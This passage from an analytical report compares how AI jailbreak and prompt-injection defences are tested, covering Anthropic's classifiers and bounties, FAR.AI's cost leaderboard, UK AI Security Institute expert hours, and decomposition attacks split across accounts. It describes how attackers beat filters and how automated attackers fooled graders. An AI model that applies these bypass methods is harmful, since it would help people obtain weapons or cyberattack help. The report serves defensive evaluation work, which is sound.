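Automated attackers can also learn to fool the grader instead of the model. Nasr and colleagues saw this in one of their reinforcement-learning attacks, where the score rose without any meaningful success, so they checked all the reported attacks by hand. On AgentDojo, the usual test is whether the agent performed a particular action, such as sending an email to the attacker's address, which leaves less to judgement. Grader errors are therefore unlikely to explain increases in attack success rate from a few percent to more than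 90%.

Grading rules matter more when differences are small. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successes in 945 contests under their main rules, but 152 when they searched the whole of each answer for forbidden text. In some of the additional cases, the answer only repeated text that the attacker had supplied. In one scenario with 15 contests, Claude had no failures under the main rules and 11 under the whole-answer search.

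### Which defences the tests covered

Nasr and colleagues chose the 12 defences, mostly from research papers, to represent different techniques, so the failures don't show what share of all defences would fail. Model Armor, however, is a commercial Google product, and companies also released PromptGuard and the Protect AI filter. The published rates are for one added defence at a time, whereas large developers usually combine several. Nasr and colleagues say that stacking filters did not stop their attacks, but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

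Some of the apparent protection also made the model much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no added defence, but only 39 percent with PIGuard, the filter that resisted attacks best. Adjusting PIGuard to interfere less might also reduce its resistance.

Both AgentDojo studies left out an important group of defences, in which the agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text. CaMeL and IPIGuard (a different system from PIGuard) work this way. Nasr and colleagues excluded them because planted text cannot change a plan the agent has already made, so the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. This protection comes from the system's structure rather than from recognising attacks, but it suits only some tasks. An agent that must read an email to find out what to do next cannot plan all its actions in advance,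 and both teams say a fair test would need tasks of that kind.

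## Anthropic's classifiers under repeated red-teaming

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, pays outsiders to attack its filters and has rebuilt them several times in response. The filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, were originally meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published test results for each generation, so outsiders can follow what the attackers found and what the company changed, though nearly all the figures come from the company itself.

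### Two filters and a bounty

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they called a constitution, and had a language model generate sample requests and answers of each kind. They translated many of these samples, paraphrased them or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, then trained two classifiers on the samples. One checked the user's input. The other checked only the model's output, as the model produced it, and could stop an answer midway.

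The classifiers were meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. A novice attempting a long technical process needs correct, detailed help with nearly every step, so a jailbreak that works on only a few questions is of limited use. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with an attacker who has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and it leaves out retries, which would help the attacker.

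To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively participated. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer passed if it had at least half the relevant detail a model without safeguards would give. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could revise a submission once after learning which answers had passed.

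Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours red-teaming the classifiers (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports passed on all ten questions. When answers needed full detail instead of half, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports combined. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it. Sharma and colleagues also note that participants earned their reward for answers with half the detail and had no reason to look for anything stronger. But the best reports mostly exploited the grading program, and the researchers thought many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores indicated.

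One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because a software error let through up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, though a real attacker would still have received the text.

They then built a more practical version. It increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and used 23.7 percent more computing than the model alone. They relied on automated tests for this version. About 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts succeeded 86 percent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 percent of the time with them. No single method got the model to answer all ten test questions, which the researchers took as a sign that the classifiers stopped universal jailbreaks too.

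Some of those attempts were designed to get past classifiers, so the set was harder than a list of old prompts, but it was still fixed. The researchers also replayed a sample of prompts from the bounty. The practical version blocked more of these prompts than the prototype had, but the researchers cautioned that the participants had been attacking the prototype.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people got past at least one question, and they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and they shared $55,000. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic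 considered borderline.

This does not contradict the earlier bounty. If all hours of effort are equally productive, then by the rule of three, no discovery in 4,720 hours is compatible with a true rate of up to about one per 1,600 hours. In practice, productivity varies, since one skilled person may achieve more than 100 beginners. Anthropic also announced the cash prizes only on the third day, so the late successes may be due to the money as well as the time.

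Two features of the demonstration helped the attackers. They learned immediately from a grading program whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real criminal might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and updated the classifiers once someone bypassed them.

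### Checking the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found two classes of attack that got past the pair of filters, in part because each filter saw only one side of the conversation. The meaning of an answer can depend on the question, so a classifier that sees only the answer may be unable to recognise it as harmful. Masking is similar in that no single share reveals the secret, though the researchers do not make this comparison.

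Anthropic replaced its earlier pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the user's input and then keeps scoring the input and answer together as the model writes the answer. This needed no new training method, because Anthropic's ordinary input classifier already worked well in the new role. But the exchange classifier used a larger model to check outputs, so it took about 50 percent more compute to run than the pair.

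The next version used less compute by checking in two stages. A small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10 percent of it to a larger one. A flag at the first stage led to a second check rather than a refusal, so the researchers could set the small classifier to flag freely.

In the final version, a linear probe does the first check. As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

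The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second stage, which added the probe's score, weighted at 0.55, to a trained classifier's score, weighted at 0.45. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a combination of this kind stopped more attacks than either the probe or the classifier alone, apparently because the two made different mistakes.

The researchers then had people attack each version. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

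| Version | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
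| Final, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Anthropic measured the final version's refusal rate by running the classifier in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged one query in 2,000, or 0.05 percent. In its announcement, Anthropic calls this an 87 percent drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper. Relative to the researchers' version of the old pair, the drop is only about a third, and the two intermediate versions refused fewer queries than the final one. The saving in computing is much clearer, since Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1 percent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

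### How much the counts can show

The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities more than halved when the exchange classifier replaced the two filters, but the rates are based on small counts. The intervals in the table treat the vulnerabilities as Poisson counts, meaning rare, independent events that occur at a constant rate. The first two intervals overlap almost entirely. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random among the 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

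The evidence for the redesign as a whole is better. The three newer versions together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old pair, a result at least that good would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

Even this calculation is too generous, because the queries were not independent. Participants sent the final system 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour. At that speed, many queries were probably small variations on one another or came from a program. The number of different ideas people tried would be a better denominator, but it is hard to count.

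The bounty also changed between versions. For the two-stage and final systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers, and gave participants old questions along with the grading criteria. These changes should have made serious attacks more likely. But Anthropic also stopped deducting queries from participants' credits, which may have led to more queries without more ideas for attacks, and it paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. It replaced four of the eight questions, and the filters protected different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of model matters little, but the combined effect of the other changes is hard to guess.

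Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the old system let participants get answers to all eight questions at half the detail. By their own estimates, this took an average of 27 hours' work. The exchange classifier had one such vulnerability, which took 100 hours. The only high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours and did not cover all eight questions. An organised group could easily put in this much work, though it is a lot for an individual working for a prize.

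### Experts outside the bounty

No participant in the bounty for the two-stage version found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many experts there were or how long they took.

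So bounty participants had made 569,000 queries without finding something that a few specialists could find. The WhibOx contests had the same limitation, since a program's survival depended on which teams entered. The finding that the final version has no known universal jailbreak also comes from a bounty, with far fewer queries. The researchers report no similar expert attack on that version.

### What a jailbreak does to the model's answers

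A jailbreak that gets past a filter can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two jailbreaks on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent correctly under normal conditions, 32.3 percent under the first jailbreak and 49 percent under the second.

Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25 percent right. The first jailbreak therefore left the model with about 15 percent of its advantage over guessing, while the second left it with about half. Someone who used the first jailbreak to get technical instructions would receive many wrong answers, and a novice could not tell which were wrong.

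But a defender can't count on this loss. Cunningham and colleagues were concerned by how much the two results differed, since attackers can probably find other methods that preserve more of the model's ability. An exam also only roughly measures how well the model would help with a dangerous project, where the user may be able to ask again and compare answers.

### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model with strong hacking abilities to the public as Claude Fable 5, with added filters for cyberattacks that used the same two-stage design. When these filters flag a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Fable 5's *System Card* (2026) describes several tests of the filters before release.

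Two outside groups tested the final launch version of Fable 5. An unnamed partner tried harmful single requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. Skilled testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed their own jailbreak within a few hours and got answers to single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. The two tests may have used different requests, but the first test alone would not have revealed this weakness.

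After about two more days, the Institute's testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a longer malicious task, but could not reliably get it to finish one. The Institute described these results as interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, held a public bounty with about 100,000 attempts and around 1,000 hours of effort. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic lists important limits on these results. Participants could not use highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block, and those in the public bounty attacked another Claude model with similar but not identical filters.

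Anthropic's automated attacker could backtrack after being blocked and had up to 400 turns per task. It completed 5 percent of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57 percent with Claude Opus 4.8 and 73 percent with Opus 4.7 under their normal safeguards. The test may favour the classifiers somewhat, because Anthropic had used attacks from internal automated red-teamers to improve them.

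Another firm, Trajectory Labs, found a method that exploited a flaw in Firefox, using Opus 4.8 with filters very similar to Fable 5's. It had developed the method against an earlier version of the filters and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. This is only one case, but it gives a rough idea of how long an update delays someone who has already beaten the previous version. Anthropic expects the filters to withstand only "several days of continuous attack" by top experts, and plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

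### Repairs and what they cost

Anthropic had to make a repair within weeks. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its filters. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the method got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same and considered the bypass minor.

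It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The 99 percent figure covers only the method Anthropic had trained the classifier to block, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new method.

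People also disagreed about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model soon after launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. In July Anthropic proposed a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4 (critical). The rating is the sum of scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it.

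Such a scale helps a company decide what to fix first, but "no critical jailbreak" is a weaker claim than "no universal jailbreak". Even a method that works on every task gets a lower initial rating if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, because it scores zero for how easily others could obtain it. Anthropic can raise the final rating if it thinks the formula understates the danger.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Fable 5.1, reports that the company has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Trajectory Labs tested the model for about 74 hours, using about 6,500 requests, and found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers produced a working exploit by also using a weaker model. Anthropic argues that weaker models could probably have produced similar results without Fable 5.1. Gray Swan's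 automated attacker got useful information on two of 200 test questions, both of which also had legitimate uses.

Strong filters on these models have blocked far more than one harmless query in 2,000. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it could not yet reliably separate out the dangerous ones. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic then rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful content. But the new classifier lets more requests through, so red-teaming of the earlier one does not establish how well the new one resists an attacker.

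The filters also have to be running. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its biology classifiers had been off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. Cunningham and colleagues had already warned that faults in the surrounding software can be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak, and they recommend testing the system end to end. A bounty on the public version of a model would not reveal that another route to the model had no filter.

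## Tests that measure the time and money needed to defeat a safeguard

Anthropic's bounties gave a rough idea of how many hours it takes to get past one company's filters. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, attacked models from four companies with the same tools and estimated the cost of breaking each one. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack we ran".

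Those attacks came from a fixed set. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from published papers, public code and online forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. The researchers left out every method that revises an attack in response to the model's answers, because running those methods at this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

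### From 1,500 jailbreaks to a price

The researchers wrote 72 harmful requests for each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They first tried every jailbreak on eight requests per area, which took 60,000 conversations per model. If a jailbreak worked on at least half of the eight, they tried it on 24 others. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in at least one area.

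| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal, of 500 expert jailbreaks | Average cost of finding one at random | Estimated cost of the first one, by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |

The average cost is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that the search cost about $3,700 in total for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

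A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the researchers also estimated the cost for someone who stops at the first success. This attacker takes the jailbreaks in random order and tries each on eight requests. If at least half work, the attacker continues to 103 requests, and stops on finding a jailbreak that works on three-quarters of them. The expected cost is

price per attempt × attempts per jailbreak × jailbreaks tried × redundancy factor

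The number of attempts per jailbreak is 8 + *s* × (103 − 8), where *s* is the share of jailbreaks that get past the first eight requests. If *s* is 5 percent, the number is about 13. If one jailbreak in 60 is universal, the attacker makes about 765 attempts, which cost about $77 at ten cents each. The redundancy factor raises the estimate when the successful jailbreaks are near copies of one another, since the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find. The prices cover use of the model but not anyone's time or the work of building the tools.

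By this second method, defeating Gemini's safeguards cost more than $300 in every area, so "under $300" is true only of the average. The method also changes which area looks weakest. Grok's cyber safeguards were its cheapest to defeat by the average, at $24, but cost $206 by the second method, more than in any other area where the random search succeeded. The four models rank in the same order by both methods.

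The table leaves out biology for Grok and Gemini because the random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement therefore wrongly suggests that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every area. The expert's jailbreaks did no better against Grok in biology, although ten of them had worked on the previous version, Grok 4.3. The grading programs may have overlooked some successes, since they missed a third of the successful biology answers in a sample that people had labelled. Across all areas, they missed about 24 percent of successes and wrongly counted about 2 percent of failures as successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher.

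### What "held" means

None of the 1,500 jailbreaks tried on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in any area, which was the threshold for success. A jailbreak that worked on half the requests would not have counted, though it could still help someone who needed only a few answers.

If none of 1,000 random jailbreaks succeeds, up to 0.3 percent of all possible combinations could still be universal, by the rule of three. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so over 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain.

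The $14,200 figure is the same uncertainty stated in money. Timm and colleagues say they are 95 percent confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would have to spend at least this much to find it. This claim can hold only for an attacker who searches the same pool in the same way.

Even for that attacker, the $14,200 estimate looks too high. It is the same whether or not the attacker first tests each jailbreak on eight requests, although this step cut the estimates for Grok and Gemini to between about a fifth and an eleventh of their original values. If nearly every jailbreak fails on those eight requests, the attacker makes eight attempts per jailbreak instead of 103, which would reduce the estimate to about $1,100. Timm and colleagues do not make this calculation. Claude and GPT would still be the most expensive to break, but the gap between them and Grok's weakest area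 would be about tenfold, not the "over a hundredfold" that FAR.AI reports.

Experts free to invent their own attacks have done much better. GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, also withstood all 1,500 jailbreaks. But according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

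Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours. Before releasing the model, OpenAI blocked the attacks the institute had reported, so FAR.AI may have faced stronger safeguards than the institute did. The institute expected further red-teaming to find similar attacks. It had also needed only a few hours to get Claude Fable 5 to answer single cyber requests.

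FAR.AI uses its tests to propose a Minimal Standard for Safeguards and does not present them as proof of security. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the tested kinds should reliably produce usable help in the five areas. Developers could meet it with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly. A model that fails has a serious weakness that better engineering could have prevented. Because version 1.0 covers only fixed attacks, a model that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack outside the set.

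Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection is reasonable, since Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment in safeguards. FAR.AI has promised to update the leaderboard as companies release new models, but the July results do not cover Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

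### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute measures effort in its own experts' working time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. Testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

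A jailbreak counted only if it made the model comply with a high proportion of the requests it had been trained to refuse. The institute says its jailbreaks extract answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This measure is stricter than FAR.AI's, which did not consider accuracy.

The 40-fold increase compares two unnamed models, so it is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The two times also measure somewhat different work, because the tester found and applied a publicly known weakness on the earlier model, while the later model required a new jailbreak. Blocking the public method alone might have raised the time sharply. The institute attributes the wider progress to additional layers of safeguards and to faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks.

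By the time of the report, the institute's team had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its 2026 results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 fit this record, but they concern cyber misuse, and the report describes safeguards against biological misuse as among the strongest.

The effort needed can vary as much between areas of misuse as between models. In a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute described a jailbreak for biological misuse that took five hours and one for other harmful content that took 10 minutes. Models that anyone can download are harder to protect, because an attacker can switch off any separate filter and cheaply remove the model's training to refuse. Davies estimated that the effort differs by a factor of about 15.

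More capable models were not much harder to break. In data from a public red-teaming competition, a model's score on a standard science exam accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

### What a cost figure depends on

FAR.AI's results show how much the tester's skill matters. About 6 percent of the random jailbreaks were universal against Grok, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. For Gemini the shares were about 2 and 46 percent. If each attempt costs the same, someone with the expert's experience would pay roughly a twelfth as much to break Grok as someone trying random jailbreaks, and less than a twentieth as much to break Gemini. Hiring an expert might cost more than this saves, but a criminal with the same skills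 wouldn't need to hire one.

A figure in hours has a similar problem. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to defeat could take a novice weeks, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert. Readers also need to know how many people tried, since the fastest of 20 testers will usually beat one tester working alone.

An attacker's access and knowledge of the defence can also change how much time or money an attack takes, as they did for ANSSI's protected AES. FAR.AI's testers used the ordinary paid interfaces, which also let them set the model's standing instructions and supply invented earlier messages. Someone using a consumer app might not be able to do either. A developer may also offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers, in which case each version needs to be measured separately.

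The definition of success varies even more. In ACE, a benchmark covered by gentic.news, an automated attacker tries to break AI agents, and the testers add up the price of every word it processes. Breaking Grok 4.1 Fast cost $0.52 and breaking Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $10.21. These prices are far below FAR.AI's, but ACE tested smaller, cheaper models as agents. ACE compares the cost with what the attacker could gain, which makes sense for theft but is harder to apply to a terrorist who isn't seeking profit.

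Other testers report a success rate instead of a price. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 49 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. But one success is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak, so multiplying these attempt counts by the price of an attempt would not give a figure comparable to FAR.AI's.

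Some official tests don't report the time or money needed to defeat a safeguard. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. This shows that the safeguards can fail, but not whether one platform's took five minutes to defeat and another's took five weeks.

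An estimate of what it costs to defeat a safeguard should also be dated, because publishing an attack can reduce the cost of using it to almost nothing. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area tested. The estimate should therefore separate the cost of finding a jailbreak from the cost of reusing it, as a Common Criteria score does. A developer can raise the cost again by blocking the method, as OpenAI did with the institute's attacks.

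Even a well-documented price doesn't show what the attacker gets for the money. A $50 jailbreak that yields only textbook chemistry matters less than a $5,000 one that yields a working weapon design. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating the severity of jailbreaks by criteria similar to Anthropic's.

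### Upper limits and failed searches

The time and money spent on a successful attack on a safeguard are only an upper limit on what the easiest attack would take, just as the number of traces used to break a chip is only an upper limit on how many are needed. The tester may have been lucky, so a second team starting from nothing could take longer, but anyone who obtains the finished jailbreak can skip the search.

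A failed search does not set a lower limit on the cost of defeating a safeguard. If a team spends $14,000 on one method and finds nothing, that is evidence that the method will usually cost more than a few thousand dollars. If its expected cost were $1,000, the chance of finding nothing after spending $14,000 would be about one in a million. But the result sets no lower limit for a different method, which might succeed for $20. Similarly, analysing a million traces with a first-order attack does not show how many traces a second-order attack needs.

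The two kinds of figure therefore should not appear in the same column without a warning. FAR.AI marks its failed searches with a "greater than" sign, which is correct for random search through its own pool, but a reader comparing $58 with $14,200 could easily think both are what it costs to break the models.

### What official guidance asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models should test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and consider how attackers could get around them. This is close to a call for testing with adaptive attackers, but developers can still choose much of the method themselves.

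In Britain, the AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards are also voluntary. The institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve and to gather evidence, for instance by red-teaming, that the safeguards achieve it. In the United States, California and New York require developers of frontier models to publish safety reports, and a law in Illinois will require outside auditors to assess the developers' safety practices. When FAR.AI published its results, Congress had passed no specific safety requirements for these models.

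The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* argues that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. It recommends that developers report in a standard form how easily attackers can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs after a bypass. It also asks for results on harmless requests, since a filter that blocks all of biology would be expensive to defeat but would also block biologists' legitimate work. Each major version available to customers should be assessed separately, the paper recommends.

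## Where the comparison between chips and AI models holds and fails

Researchers have compared machine learning with cryptography since at least 2018, but mostly in general terms. That year, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* reviewed Saltzer and Schroeder's principles for designing secure systems to identify what machine learning still needed to offer guarantees as strong as cryptography's. Nasr and colleagues point out that cryptographers define security against every possible attacker with a given amount of computing power. They think testing a language-model defence has more in common with ordinary computer security, where experts write a separate attack for each target.

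This difference matters, Schneier (2026) explains in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, because adding one bit to a key gives the defender slightly more work but doubles the attacker's. Computer security, by contrast, is an arms race in which the advantage can change sides overnight. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes the safety training of language models as an arms race too, because developers patch one attack at a time and leave many similar ones open.

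Masking falls between the two because its protection depends on how noisy the chip is, so masked chips are a closer comparison for AI safeguards than ciphers are. The table lists the nine cases and separates published comparisons from inferences based only on the cases.

| Feature | Chips and encryption software | AI safeguards | Does the likeness hold? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing parts separately misses what they reveal together | Masked smart cards; the masking scheme with reused masks | Separate input and output filters; tasks split across accounts | Yes, but with the roles reversed | Inference |
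| Knowing the design makes an attack easier | ANSSI's AES; white-box programs | MELON; image detectors | Yes, by very different amounts | Published as a general principle |
| A defence can pass a known test and stay weak | First-order leakage tests in certification | Image defences; prompt-injection filters | Yes | Published for AI, inference for chips |
| Everyone can agree whether an attack worked | The key is right or wrong | Harmful help is a matter of degree | Not for jailbreaks | Published for images and text, inference for chips |
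| Each added layer has a predictable effect | Masking on a noisy chip | No known equivalent for language models | No | Published for cryptography in general |
| The best attack so far sets only an upper limit on cost | Trace counts, certification scores, contest survival times | Expert hours and dollars | Yes | Inference |
| The defender can watch and repair the system after release | Rarely | Hosted models only | Only for downloadable models | Inference |

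Some differences between chips and AI models don't apply to every system. Image classifiers resemble chips in that a successful attack is easy to recognise, because the label is wrong. White-box programs resemble downloadable AI models, because the attacker can run, read and alter both.

### Parts that reveal more together

In Anthropic's older pair of filters, the output filter checked only one of two parts that had to be read together, as a first-order test of a masked chip does. This was one reason Anthropic replaced the pair with the exchange classifier.

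This comparison is loose, however. A perfect share reveals nothing about the secret, however well someone measures it, but Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguised answers are recognisable without the question, so better training might have fixed part of the output filter's weakness. In the other class of attack they describe, the input filter received the whole request, broken up inside a longer harmless text, and made an ordinary error in failing to recognise it.

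Decomposition attacks are a better match for masking. The attacker splits a harmful task into requests that a service should grant to anyone, then combines the answers elsewhere. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that honest users make the same requests, so even a perfect judge of single requests could not tell attackers from honest users. More sensitive first-order tests fail against masking for the same reason.

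But the attacker and defender switch roles in a decomposition attack. A chip designer splits a secret so that an attacker who reads one part learns nothing. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a request so that the defender learns nothing from each part. The defender is also worse off than an attacker facing a masked chip, who records all the parts in one trace, whereas an AI service may receive them through accounts that it can't connect.

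Sun and colleagues analysed an ideal defender that sees every request and every link between accounts that the service can establish. It knows exactly what each answer would contribute to a harmful task, but not who combines the answers outside the service. If the attacker has a fixed plan and never retries, the result depends on how honest users behave. The defender can be stricter with newcomers when honest users return through recognisable accounts and attackers arrive through new ones, but it has to treat both groups alike when honest users also arrive through new accounts.

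Blocking attackers' and honest users' requests at the same low rate gives little protection. The 91 tasks in the experiments had 365 pieces in total, or about four each. If the service blocks 1 percent of the requests for each piece, at least 96 percent of four-piece attacks get through on the first attempt. A higher rate would stop more attacks but also turn away more honest users.

Sun and colleagues proved that, for any fixed low limit on how often a safeguard blocks honest users, an attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as retries increase. An automated attacker that learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked each request succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for one with a fixed approach.

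They also tested ten defences on the attacks and on 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces. They allowed each defence to block at most 1 percent of these honest requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. None stopped the attacks while staying within both limits. On kinds of task new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99 percent of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second.

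Joint inspection works when the service can tell which requests belong together, as it can within one conversation. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a monitor that looks for clusters of harmful requests across separate conversations. The monitor reduced misuse, but split-up tasks could still often get past it. Sun and colleagues suggest more reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers. The first two would make the service less private or less accessible to honest users.

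### Knowledge of the design

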